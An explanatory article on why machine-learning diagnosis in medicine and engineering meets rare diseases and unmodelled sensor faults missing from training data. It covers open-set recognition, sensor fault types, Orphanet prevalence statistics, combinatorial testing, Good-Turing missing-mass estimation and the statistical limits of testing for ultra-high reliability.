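# Rare Diseases and Unmodelled Sensor Failures: Incomplete Training Data in Medicine and Engineering

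## What does it mean for a disease or a sensor failure to be missing from the data?

A machine-learning model learns from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. In medicine, such models suggest a diagnosis from scans, photographs, doctors' notes or lists of symptoms. In engineering, they use measurements from aircraft, factories or buildings to indicate whether something has broken. In both fields the examples come from recorded cases, which is a weakness because some diseases are so rare, and some equipment failures so unexpected, that the records contain few or no cases of them.

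A rare disease is one that affects fewer people than an official threshold. The European Union sets the threshold at 5 in 10,000 people. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization, used the same figure in a resolution of May 2025. HIFA's *Resolution on Rare Diseases officially adopted at the 78th World Health Assembly* quotes it as "fewer than 1 in 2000 individuals". The United States instead uses a total number of patients, 200,000 nationwide. "Ultra-rare" has no single legal definition, but a strict one is fewer than 1 person in 1,000,000.

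In engineering, a failure mode is a distinct way that a component or system can stop doing what it should. Sensors are an awkward case because the readings that might reveal a failure come from the failing sensor.

### How a classifier divides up its inputs

Many diagnostic models are classifiers. The developer collects cases and attaches a label to each, such as a confirmed diagnosis or the name of a fault. Software turns each case into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The resulting boundaries divide the space into regions, and a new case gets the label of the region it lands in.

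This procedure can extend a region far from the examples that produced it. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) illustrates this with four known classes whose regions fill the whole plane, including large areas without examples. Two further classes that appear only in testing fall inside those regions, so the classifier mislabels them as known classes.

The output layer has the same effect. A typical neural network computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Suppose a model covers three diseases and a patient's scores are 2, 0.5 and 0. The probabilities are about 74%, 16% and 10%. The formula always makes them add up to 100%, which leaves no share for "none of these", even when the patient has a fourth disease.

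This design is harmless under the closed-set assumption, which is that every case met in use belongs to a class present in the training data. Geng and colleagues give medical diagnosis and fault diagnosis as examples of fields where this assumption is unrealistic. *Managing the unknown* (2023), a later survey, notes that when it fails, the resulting misclassifications often come with high confidence.

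An example of this assumption appears in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, where Balaban, Saxena and colleagues built a small network to classify the condition of an electromechanical actuator, a motor-driven device that moves a load. The network has seven outputs: one for a healthy system, two for mechanical faults and four for sensor faults. Their scoring allowed for a fault that the network detected without identifying it, but the network had no output for any other kind of fault.

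Researchers sometimes put a number on how far a test departs from the closed-set assumption. With $C_{train}$ classes in training and $C_{test}$ in testing, Geng and colleagues define openness as

$$O = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\,C_{train}}{C_{train} + C_{test}}}$$

Openness would be 0 if the seven-class network were tested only on its own seven classes. It would be about 0.06 if the test covered nine classes, including those seven, and about 0.29 if it covered twenty-one. The formula suits laboratory tests, where the experimenter decides which classes to hold back, but nobody knows $C_{test}$ in a hospital or a power plant.

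### Diagnostic models and systems that read sensors

Medical models vary widely in their inputs. *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI* (2026), a review of diagnostic AI for rare diseases in children, found 81 studies. Of these, 25 used health records, insurance claims or clinical text, 17 used photographs of faces, and 13 used other medical images. Some of the systems rank candidate diseases instead of naming one, so a doctor can still use the result if the right disease is in fourth place. But a ranking over a fixed catalogue cannot include a disease outside it. Large language models have no fixed list of outputs because they write their answers as free text, but the diseases they can usefully name still depend on what people have written down.

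In engineering, fault diagnosis means using sensor data to decide whether something has failed, and which part failed in which way. A control system acts on the readings. If a thermostat is set to 21 °C and its thermometer has frozen at 19 °C, the heating stays on however hot the room becomes. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested forecasting models by corrupting their input histories but not the forecast target, because a broken sensor changes the record and not the physical process. A forecasting model has no list of classes, but it relies on the similar assumption that readings will relate to the world as they did during training.

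A strange reading can come from a faulty sensor or from a fault in the system it measures. Balaban and colleagues define a sensor fault as an unexpected deviation in the signal when nothing is wrong with the system under test. In their actuator, the temperature reading at the ball screw's nut could rise because the thermometer had developed an offset or because surface damage to the screw was causing friction. In *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Jombo, Zhang and Lu (2024) call distinguishing between these two kinds of fault the most significant challenge in the field.

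### What faulty readings look like

Suppose a thermometer takes five readings as a room warms from 20 °C to 22 °C. The common faults would alter the record as follows.

| Fault | Effect on the reading | Five readings (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Matches the temperature | 20.0, 20.5, 21.0, 21.5, 22.0 |
| Bias | Adds a constant offset, here 2 °C | 22.0, 22.5, 23.0, 23.5, 24.0 |
| Drift | Adds an offset that grows, here by 0.3 °C per reading | 20.0, 20.8, 21.6, 22.4, 23.2 |
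| Frozen value | Repeats an old reading | 20.0, 20.5, 20.5, 20.5, 20.5 |
| Spike | Jumps briefly to an extreme value | 20.0, 20.5, 85.0, 21.5, 22.0 |
| Dropout | Goes missing for a while | 20.0, 20.5, –, –, 22.0 |

Only the spike and the dropout stand out at a glance. Someone who saw only the biased, drifting or frozen record would have little reason to suspect a fault. Even a dropout can go unnoticed. Balaban and colleagues model loss of signal as a reading of zero, which is an ordinary winter temperature on a Celsius thermometer.

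Balaban and colleagues also describe scaling, in which the sensor multiplies the true signal by some factor, and intermittent faults, which come and go. Jombo and colleagues include crosstalk, where a sensor responds to something it should not measure, and saturation, where the true value is outside the sensor's range. The benchmark by Windmann and colleagues includes timing faults, which stretch or compress part of the record.

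The names of sensor faults also have no fixed meanings. In *Tureis*, a method for finding faulty sensors in smart homes, Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari (2026) call one isolated stray reading an "outlier" and a run of readings that change far too fast a "spike". Windmann and colleagues use "spike" for a disturbance of a single time step, while in the review by Jombo and colleagues, spikes recur at regular intervals. A dataset with many "spikes" in one sense may therefore contain none in another, and its labels will not show the difference.

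### Three degrees of absence

"Missing from the data" covers situations that call for different remedies. The terms used below are sparse, unrecorded and undescribed.

A sparse class has a few examples. In *Experience with Single Domain Generalization in Real World Medical Imaging Deployments*, Banerjee, Srivathsan and Gupta (2026) searched brain scans of 52 children for images that mark where seizures begin, which made up 316 of 5,616 images, or 5.6%. The number of independent examples is closer to 52, since images from one child resemble each other. Data on a disease below the legal threshold can be even sparser, because a hospital may have two or three patients. Examples of sensor faults can be just as sparse. Balaban and colleagues searched the literature for realistic fault sizes and found very few references that showed actual sensor faults. Their figures for scaling faults draw on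 three earlier works.

An unrecorded class is one that experts have described but that has no examples in the training data. Hutchinson-Gilford progeria, a genetic disease that gives children some of the features of old age, has been in the medical literature since the nineteenth century, yet a training set of one hospital's photographs will probably include no child who has it. Intermittent faults were an unrecorded class for the seven-output actuator network. Its designers defined these faults, called them the hardest to diagnose, and said that they cause many problems in real systems, but did not simulate any for the network to train on. Geng and colleagues use the name "unknown known" for such classes, which have no samples but do have usable side-information, such as a list of attributes.

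A class that nobody has described yet can be identified only in hindsight. Researchers first described VEXAS syndrome, an inflammatory disease that mostly affects older men, in 2020. Hospitals had already treated patients with it under other names, such as relapsing polychondritis, an inflammation of cartilage. A training set from 2015 might therefore include several people with VEXAS but no VEXAS class, with each person under a label that later turned out to be wrong.

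Until the late 1970s, engineers had no account of memory errors caused by alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in a chip's own packaging. If such a chip stores a temperature of 21 °C as the binary number 00010101 and the leading bit flips, the stored value becomes 149. On a chart this looks like any other spike, so a spike detector might well catch it. The diagnosis would still be wrong, and a technician who replaced the thermometer would see the fault return. An undescribed mechanism can have a familiar signature, so it is not always clear whether a fault is missing from the training data.

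Unrecorded and undescribed classes are both unseen, meaning that the training data contain no examples labelled as belonging to them. Whether a class is unseen depends on the dataset, since a disease with no patients at one hospital may have thirty at a specialist centre.

### Familiar classes under changed conditions

A model can also fail on a disease or fault that its training data cover well, because something else about the input has changed. In a driving example from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), a bicycle is a new category for a system whose training data had none, while nightfall changes how familiar categories look. New classes are usually called semantic shift, and changed inputs are called covariate shift. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), where $X$ is the input and $Y$ is the class, covariate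 shift changes the distribution $P(X)$ but not the set of classes, while semantic shift changes both $P(Y)$ and $P(X)$.

The conditions changed in the brain-scan project because the first hospital used a Philips scanner and the second a Siemens, but the task was the same at both. Balaban and colleagues also changed the conditions in their experiment, training the actuator network at loads of about 900 pounds and testing it at about 1,800. This tests whether the network works under a new operating condition, but not how it would respond to an eighth kind of fault.

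Ideally, a model should still recognise a familiar disease on a new scanner but decline to name a disease for which it has no class. In practice, these cases can be hard to tell apart. *Time series Forecasting to detect anomalous behaviours in Multiphase Flow Meters* (2023) describes a monitor that tracks the residual, the gap between the measured value and the forecast, in instruments that measure mixed flows. A sudden bias shifts the average residual at once, but slow drift moves it so gradually that an operator could mistake the fault for a natural change in working conditions.

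A heart-disease model that Banerjee and colleagues tested at the Mayo Clinic falls between the categories. It was trained to detect narrowed coronary arteries from electrocardiograms taken during exercise, using data from 1,000 patients seen in 2010. Among 200 other patients from that year, 79% of those the model flagged as diseased had the disease, and about 82% of those it cleared did not. Among 92 patients from 2025, the figures were 46% and 49%. A change in the proportion of sick patients could not by itself explain both drops, because it would lower one figure and raise the other. The model's 2025 results did not help identify sick patients, since 46% of the flagged patients and 51% of the cleared ones had the disease, a difference that means little with so few patients.

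Banerjee and colleagues trace the drop to a change in referral. Before 2012, doctors sent patients for the confirming test only if the trace showed a dip known as S-T depression. Patients who had the disease without the dip never got a confirmed label, so the 2010 data left them out. Later the clinic began to refer them as well. Although coronary artery disease was a familiar class throughout, one form of it was missing from the training data, just as a rare disease might be, because of the rule about who got tested.

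### Two senses of "unmodelled"

When engineers call a failure unmodelled, they may mean that a learned model's training data contain no example of it, or that the designers never considered it, so no equation, alarm or procedure covers it. A failure can be unmodelled in one sense but not the other. A hand-written rule that rejects any room temperature above 60 °C will catch the reading of 85 °C in the table above even if no such reading ever occurred in the data. Years of logs may also contain a fault that nobody has noticed or named.

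Designers often manufacture training data because real sensor faults are scarce, so the data contain only the faults they chose to include. *Fault Detection and Classification of Aerospace Sensors* (2022) starts from clean flight records and simulations and adds faults at random times. The designers chose drift for airspeed, because ice or rain can clog the probe, and offsets or extra noise for the vanes that measure the angle of the airflow. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), which simulates vibration sensors on structures, takes its seven fault categories from earlier literature and its designers' own experience. It also names an effect that it leaves out, a change in how firmly the sensor is attached as its mounting loosens or degrades. A model trained on that benchmark would have no example of a loosening mount, and a high score on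 the benchmark would not reveal the gap.

Even a broad catalogue of faults can omit combinations of them. The toolkit in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) covers cameras, laser scanners and radar, with separate routines for hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, mostly at four levels of severity. It applies at most one routine to any frame, so the data include two separate faults in the same frame only if someone wrote a routine for that combination.

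Medicine has no close counterpart to the designers' analysis. Engineers designed the machine, so they can go back to the drawings and look for other ways it might fail. The human body has no design drawings, and doctors have textbooks and disease catalogues that list what earlier doctors noticed in patients.

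## Why can these cases not be collected exhaustively?

Hospitals can share records and factories can log their sensors for longer to find examples of missing classes. Both methods help with sparse classes, but neither comes close to filling every gap in the training data.

### How few patients a rare disease has

The standard catalogue of rare diseases is Orphanet, a database run by a team at the French medical research institute Inserm. In *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases*, Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues (2026) counted 6,527 diseases in its July 2025 release. Totals above 10,000 also circulate, which they attribute to lists that mix levels of detail and so may count a disease, its subtypes and its group separately. Counted this way, Orphanet would have 9,784 "diseases".

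Most of these diseases have very few patients. *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) analysed 3,585 diseases for which Orphanet had usable prevalence data in 2018. Of these, 84.5% affected fewer than 1 person in 1,000,000, while the 149 most common accounted for 77% to 81% of all patients.

The 84.5% figure depends heavily on the assumption that prevalence was below 1 in 1,000,000 for all 2,840 diseases for which the only evidence was published reports of individual patients or families. This is probably right for most of them, but a disease can also have few published cases because doctors seldom recognise it.

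For 2,496 diseases, Orphanet had reports of 85,680 individual patients in total, an average of 34 per disease from the world's medical literature. Many of these reports are poor training data, since a journal article may describe a patient in a few paragraphs without the scans and test results needed to train a model. Lucano and colleagues list 325 diseases that have had no new publications for 25 years.

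The numbers are smaller within one country. A disease that affects 1 person in 1,000,000 would have about 84 patients in Germany and 10 in Sweden, and most ultra-rare diseases are rarer than that. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* applies Orphanet's figures to a population of about 63 million. It puts 3,135 diseases at or below 1 in 1,000,000 and estimates that they have 11,743 patients in total, an average of fewer than four per disease. If a disease had four patients and a developer found them all, keeping two for testing would leave two for training.

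In the South African analysis, the 404 most common diseases account for 98% of patients with a rare disease. A model that covered only those diseases would have no class for more than 3,300 others, which affect an estimated 59,000 people in that country alone.

### Patients whom the records do not identify

Collecting more patient records would not help if the records contained the wrong diagnosis. *Unveiling the depth of the knowledge gap* (Ardigò, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives 4.8 years as the average time to an accurate diagnosis of a rare disease. *KLINSE*, a paper on a support service for rare diseases, gives 4.5 years for children and 8.2 for adults in Germany. Before the accurate diagnosis, a patient's record may contain several wrong ones, and a model trained on that record will learn them as if they were right.

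Some patients never get a diagnosis. Lucano and colleagues cite an estimate from specialist centres that up to half of all people with a rare disease remain undiagnosed after doctors have tried every available test. Orphanet has a code for such patients, so they can be counted. But the code covers many different diseases, which makes it of little use as a training label.

Correctly diagnosed patients tend to be in the records of a few specialist centres. The review *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI* describes rare-disease datasets as often small, imbalanced and concentrated in such centres. Only 21 of its 81 studies included external validation, which tests a model on data from outside the set used to develop it. Concentration makes cases easier to collect, and OrphaNews reports that new referrals to the clinical centres of the European Reference Networks, which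 link rare-disease specialists across borders, grew by 160% between 2018 and 2024. But specialist centres mostly see people whom another doctor already suspected of having something unusual. Patients with mild or atypical symptoms may never reach one, much as the Mayo Clinic's referral rule kept one form of heart disease out of its data.

Nguengang Wakap and colleagues found little information on how common rare diseases are in India, China, South America and Africa. European and American records are a poor substitute because many rare diseases are genetic, and their frequency can differ between populations.

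Even a correct diagnosis can be lost when a hospital enters it into a database. Hospitals commonly use the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), whose often broad categories suit statistics and billing. Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *MIMIC-RD* that over 50% of Orphanet's rare-disease codes have no direct mapping to an ICD code. Lucano and colleagues give a more detailed account that includes SNOMED CT, a finer-grained vocabulary for clinical records.

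| Coding system | Rare diseases with at least one matching code | Rare diseases with an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | 97.4% | 6.4% |
| ICD-11 | 71.8% | 14.7% |
| SNOMED CT | 94.8% | 94.8% |

Nearly every rare disease therefore has some ICD-10 code, but in most cases it is only the closest available one and also covers other conditions. If a developer uses ICD-10 codes as labels, the training set includes the patient but has no separate label for the disease. The figures for ICD-11 may improve, because Orphanet has not finished mapping rare diseases to it. Unlike the shortage of patients, this is a gap hospitals could largely close by recording diagnoses in a more precise system.

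Another way to find diagnoses that the codes obscure is to search doctors' notes. Eiz AlDin and colleagues used a language model to search for rare diseases in the notes of 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records. The model flagged 223 patients. Four medical students checked the results and confirmed 145, counting a disease only if at least three of them agreed. These patients had 192 rare-disease diagnoses covering 120 diseases, so at least 48 of the diseases appeared in only one patient. Such a search still cannot find a disease that no doctor wrote down. The many diseases seen in only one patient also suggest that another 1,000 patients would bring many new ones, an intuition that a statistical method called Good-Turing estimation makes precise.

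### New diseases

The list of diseases to collect is also still growing. Orphanet added 738 diseases between 2020 and 2025, an average of 123 a year. It removed about 44 a year after finding that they were duplicates, belonged within another disease or were not rare. Additions ranged from 53 in 2021 to 253 in 2024. Lucano and colleagues explain that some additions came from projects to reorganise the catalogue, so the yearly figures partly reflect editorial work.

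Other estimates of the pace of discovery differ. Ardigò and colleagues cite a figure of about 260 new rare genetic diseases a year. But when they traced each non-cancer disease in their dataset to its first publication, they found that the rate of discovery had fallen since 2000, and they suggest it has reached a plateau. A delay in cataloguing could explain part of that fall. Orphanet normally lists a disease only once the literature describes at least two unrelated patients, or two members of one family if there is a clear genetic cause. A disease with one known patient would therefore normally stay unlisted until a second is described, which could take years if the disease is ultra-rare.

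### Why engineers record so few failures

Engineers usually have plenty of data, but nearly all of it comes from working equipment. A sensor that reports once a second produces about 31.5 million readings a year. A two-hour fault affects 7,200 of them, or 0.02%. Another year of logging would add the same number of readings, with perhaps one more example of the same fault.

*Diagnostics for Mechanical Systems with Unknown Fault Modes* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) identifies three situations in which fault data are likely to be incomplete. A new system has not run long enough to develop many faults. An old system may start to operate under new conditions. A safety-critical system rarely fails, because its designers had to meet strict requirements.

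Maintenance removes many of the remaining examples. Song and colleagues describe a machine that passes from healthy to faulty to failed, with repairs starting as soon as the diagnosis points to a fault. If an operator replaces a bearing after 5,000 hours, nobody learns how it would have behaved at 7,000. Similarly, a technician who recalibrates a pressure gauge every spring removes any drift, and if the log contains only the corrected reading, the evidence of the drift is lost too.

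Collecting failures by running equipment until it breaks takes a great deal of equipment. If a pump fails on average once in 100,000 hours, recording 20 failures would take about 2 million hours of operation, or 228 pumps running for a year. Recording 20 examples of a failure mode that causes 1% of the failures would take about 22,800 pumps running for a year. Breaking equipment deliberately is quicker but expensive. Jet engine makers must show that the casing will contain a fan blade that breaks off at full speed, and a full-scale test can wreck an engine to produce one recording of one kind of failure.

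Researchers often make do with artificial damage. Song and colleagues tested their method on a well-known set of bearing recordings from Case Western Reserve University. The faults in those bearings were machined to set sizes with electrical discharges. Damage from years of wear may be less regular and produce different vibrations. *Towards Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Reactor Coolant Pumps under Unknown Fault Conditions* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes field data on the pumps that circulate coolant in nuclear reactors as difficult to collect and highly imbalanced. The researchers instead used a physics-based simulation and recordings from a laboratory test rig.

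Each sensor redesign makes part of the collected failure data obsolete. Suppose a manufacturer replaces an analogue thermometer with a digital one. The old device drifted as its parts aged. The new one drifts less, but its software repeats the last reading whenever the connection drops. Ten years of logs from the old thermometer would contain many examples of drift but none of this repeated reading. A software update alone can have the same effect.

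### Counting the combinations

Song and colleagues assume that a machine has only one fault mode at a time, which keeps the list of classes short. Real systems can have several faults at once. If a system has $n$ sensors with $f$ fault types each, and no sensor has more than one fault, the number of ways for exactly $k$ sensors to be faulty is

$$\binom{n}{k} f^k$$

The first factor is the number of possible sets of faulty sensors, and the second is the number of ways to assign a fault type to each sensor in the set. With 50 sensors and five fault types, the totals are as follows.

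| Faulty sensors | Possible sets of sensors | Fault assignments per set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| 2 | 1,225 | 25 | 30,625 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 125 | 2,450,000 |
| 4 | 230,300 | 625 | 143,937,500 |

These totals do not distinguish between biases of different sizes or between the system's operating states. Suppose each fault comes in four sizes, either fault in a pair can start first, and the system has ten operating states. The 30,625 pairs then become 9.8 million cases. Recording each for one hour, one after another, would take more than 1,100 years.

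An engineer could reply that most of these cases will never happen. If each of the 50 sensors is faulty 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will be faulty together for about ten hours a year, and three or more for about ten minutes. On those figures, it would make sense to concentrate on single faults and accept some risk from simultaneous ones.

This reply is weak because it assumes that failures are independent. A failing power supply can disturb every sensor connected to it, and a technician who misreads a calibration sheet may introduce the same bias into a dozen gauges. These are common-cause failures, in which several parts fail for one shared reason. They make certain combinations of failures far more likely than calculated, but an engineer can allow for them only after identifying the shared cause.

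### What software failures suggest about testing

Software testers have a similar problem, because a program with many inputs has far more combinations of settings than anyone can try. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and NASA, counted how many conditions had to occur together to trigger each failure they examined. If a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two.

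The failures in these datasets needed only a few conditions to occur. In one dataset, covering 15 years of medical device recalls, 109 recalls had enough detail to analyse. Testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions. In bug reports for the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% of failures needed one or two conditions and none needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues also analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and again found that a few conditions were enough. NIST's *Our Research Program*, a later summary of the work, extends the limit of six to "all, or nearly all" failures in thousands of reports.

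This means far fewer tests are needed, because one test can cover many combinations at once. Kuhn and colleagues describe a device with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each. Testing every combination would take $10^{20}$ tests. But each test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers 4,845 groups of four. With $v$ values per input, covering every combination of values in every group of $n$ inputs takes at least about $v^n$ tests, or 10,000 for groups of four. Some overlap is unavoidable, so the practical figure is nearer 20,000. For pairs, one tool needed only 180 tests.

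The same approach can help with sensor faults if they occur one at a time. Suppose engineers want to simulate each of the 250 single faults under eight operating conditions, such as speed and load, each with four settings. Simulating every combination would take about 16.4 million runs. Covering every pairing of a fault with a setting, and every pairing of settings from two different conditions, could take as few as 1,000 runs.

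Combinatorial testing, which saves runs by varying every input in every test, works less well for combinations of sensor faults. If each of the 50 sensors were an input with one healthy state and five faulty ones, an efficient test plan would have about 42 sensors faulty in a typical run. The system would probably shut down, and the engineers would learn little about any particular pair. Training also needs more data than testing, since one run may be enough to expose a bug, while a model usually needs many examples of a fault to recognise it.

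There are other reasons not to apply the NIST result to sensors without further evidence. The recall study could use only 109 of 342 recalls, because the others contained too little information to count the conditions. Failures with complicated causes may well be harder to document, so the sample may favour simple ones. Kuhn and colleagues also cite tests of planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, where checking all pairs found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of others. They caution that the method may be less effective for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events, and that continuous quantities have to be divided into ranges first. Both cautions apply to sensors, because their readings are usually continuous and their faults develop over time.

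A test plan can combine only the factors that someone has listed. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its software failed to convert a number. Kuhn and colleagues count this as a failure with a single triggering condition, a horizontal velocity higher than Ariane 4's. Testing every pair of factors, or every group of six, within Ariane 4's range of velocities would not have found it.

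Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016) describe a similar limit in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures*. They studied "Mandelbugs", which are hard to reproduce because they also depend on indirect factors, such as timing or other programs running on the same computer. They write that testing combinations can find these bugs with high assurance if the indirect factors are present during the test. For a sensor, an indirect factor might be a radio transmitter next to its cable, which a tester would have no reason to include unless somebody had already suspected it.

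### What pooling can achieve

Unlike equipment failures, diseases mostly stay the same. A child with progeria in Brazil today has the same disease as one in Japan thirty years ago, so their records can go into the same dataset. Lucano and colleagues argue that only international collection can produce enough data on rare diseases. Orphanet's codes suit this because each one permanently refers to the same disease. If a disease has four patients in South Africa, the same prevalence worldwide would mean about 500 patients. Collecting their records would depend on diagnosis and record-keeping in every country involved, but the number of usable cases could grow for decades.

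Recordings of equipment failures go out of date. An airline group can pool data from a thousand identical sensors, and the data stay useful while that model is in service. Once the manufacturer changes the design, some old failure modes disappear and new ones appear that have no recorded examples. Knowledge of the physical cause carries over best to the new design. Ice can block any air-pressure probe with an exposed opening, even if the faulty readings look different on each aircraft.

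## Can the size of the gap be estimated?

It is sometimes possible to estimate how often diseases or faults missing from a dataset will turn up, even though nobody can list them. The quantity to estimate is the missing mass, the probability that the next case belongs to a class not yet observed. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts that Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre.

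### Good-Turing estimation

Their estimate needs only two counts, the number of cases $n$ and the number of classes that appear exactly once, $\Phi_1$:

$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients with one diagnosis each, and 300 of the diagnoses appear in only one patient. The estimated chance that the next patient has a diagnosis not in the records is 300/10,000, or 3%.

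To see why this works, suppose one patient is removed from the records and treated as a new arrival. That patient's diagnosis is new to the hospital if none of the other 9,999 patients has it. Repeating this for every patient gives a new diagnosis exactly 300 times out of 10,000. The real next patient should be in much the same position as the patients removed.

The exercise tests records of 9,999 patients, so it slightly overestimates what 10,000 would miss. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) gives the exact relationship: the expected missing mass after $n$ cases depends on how many classes would appear once among $n+1$. The extra case hasn't been observed, so Good-Turing uses the number of classes that appear once among the first $n$. The resulting bias is at most $1/n$, or 0.01 percentage points here. Chance matters more than this bias. *Minimax Risk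 for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about $0.61/n$, which for 10,000 patients means a typical error of at most 0.8 percentage points.

The method also applies to the search of doctors' notes in MIMIC-IV. At least 48 of its 192 rare-disease diagnoses were of diseases seen only once, so the estimated chance that the next one is of a disease not yet found is at least 25%. With so few diagnoses, the typical error could be nearly 6 percentage points. Some patients also had more than one of the diseases, which makes the cases less independent.

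A related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimator, predicts how many new classes a further sample will contain. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes it alongside Good-Turing. If the new sample is $t$ times the size of the old one, and $\Phi_2$ classes have appeared exactly twice, the first two terms of the prediction are $t\,\Phi_1 - t^2\,\Phi_2$. Suppose 120 diagnoses appear in exactly two of the hospital's 10,000 patients. Another 1,000 patients ($t = 0.1$) should then add about 29 new diagnoses.

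The Good-Turing estimator needs no assumption about how common each disease is, but its small estimates can have large relative errors. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) notes that the ratio of the estimate to the truth may not approach 1 as data accumulate, unless the frequencies of the rarest classes decrease in a regular way. If no diagnosis appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, even though unrecorded diseases still exist.

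The 3% is also only a total, so it could come from 300 missing diseases that each affect 1 patient in 10,000, or from 3,000 that each affect 1 in 100,000. A harmless rash and a fatal but treatable metabolic disease count equally if they are equally common. In engineering, a fault that occurs on one flight in 10 million adds almost nothing to the missing mass, even if it destroys the aircraft.

### When the estimate fails

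Taking a patient out of the records imitates the arrival of a new one only if the order of the cases carries no information. Statisticians call this exchangeability. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) relies on it to attach guarantees to predictions when new labels can appear. Exchangeability no longer holds when referral patterns change. If the hospital opens a rare-disease clinic, the chance that its next patient has an unrecorded diagnosis will be much higher than 3%. An estimate made from that clinic's records would be too high for the hospital's other wards.

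Wrong labels can distort the estimate in either direction. If 100 of the 10,000 patients each had a different unrecognised disease that their doctors recorded as a common one, correct labels would raise the count of diagnoses seen once to 400 and the estimate to 4%. Broad billing codes also lower the estimate when they merge several rare diseases. A clerk who enters a familiar disease under an unusual name raises it by creating a false singleton. Good-Turing therefore estimates how often a new *label* will appear, which may differ a good deal from how often patients have a new disease.

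For sensors, the estimate depends on what counts as a case. If each faulty reading is a case, a single two-hour fault counts thousands of times, so no fault type will appear exactly once and the estimate will be zero. Engineers therefore have to count fault episodes instead. A log with 20 episodes, eight of them of a type seen only once, gives an estimate of 40%, with a typical error of up to 17 points. Even this rough estimate no longer applies after a redesign, because the faults themselves change.

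Outside diagnosis, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also uses the count of singletons in a lower bound on language models' factual errors.

### The rule of three

Good-Turing covers all unseen classes together. An engineer may instead want to know how frequent one particular event could be, given that it has never happened. If the event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the probability of not seeing it at all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

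$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. This is the rule of three.

If none of 10,000 patients has progeria, the upper bound on its frequency among such patients is 3 in 10,000, which is just low enough to call the disease rare under the European definition. Showing that it affects fewer than 1 patient in 1,000,000 would take 3 million patients without a case.

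The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which nobody can calculate without some starting belief about the rate.

Aviation authorities commonly require that a catastrophic failure occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take one aircraft about 342,000 years, or a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, a century. The manufacturer could not change the design during that time. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

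### The case against relying on tests

Two papers from 1993 turned this arithmetic into a general objection. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing could establish such low failure rates. They also considered whether redundancy would help. Suppose three teams each write a program for the same task, and each program fails in one hour out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours, so a few thousand hours of testing per program would seem to be enough.

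But the assumption that the programs fail independently also needs evidence, and testing directly whether joint failures are that rare would again take billions of hours. Butler and Finelli pointed to experiments in which separately written programs had failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This is common-cause failure in software, and it can happen because programmers who never meet can still find the same part of a task difficult.

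Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that a person with almost no initial opinion about the failure rate, after seeing $t$ hours without a failure, should give the system about an even chance of surviving another $t$ hours. A thousand failure-free hours of testing would therefore justify only about 50% confidence in the next thousand. Someone who is confident of a million failure-free hours after such a test must have been nearly that confident before it began.

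The objection is that tests could not distinguish a system that fails once in a billion hours from one a thousand times worse, because both would probably get through any practical test without a failure. Neither paper shows that the better system is impossible to build.

### Heavy tails

Engineers also use tests to find problems so they can fix them. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that this process slows down if the hazards have a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of the risk comes from a great many kinds of event, each very rare.

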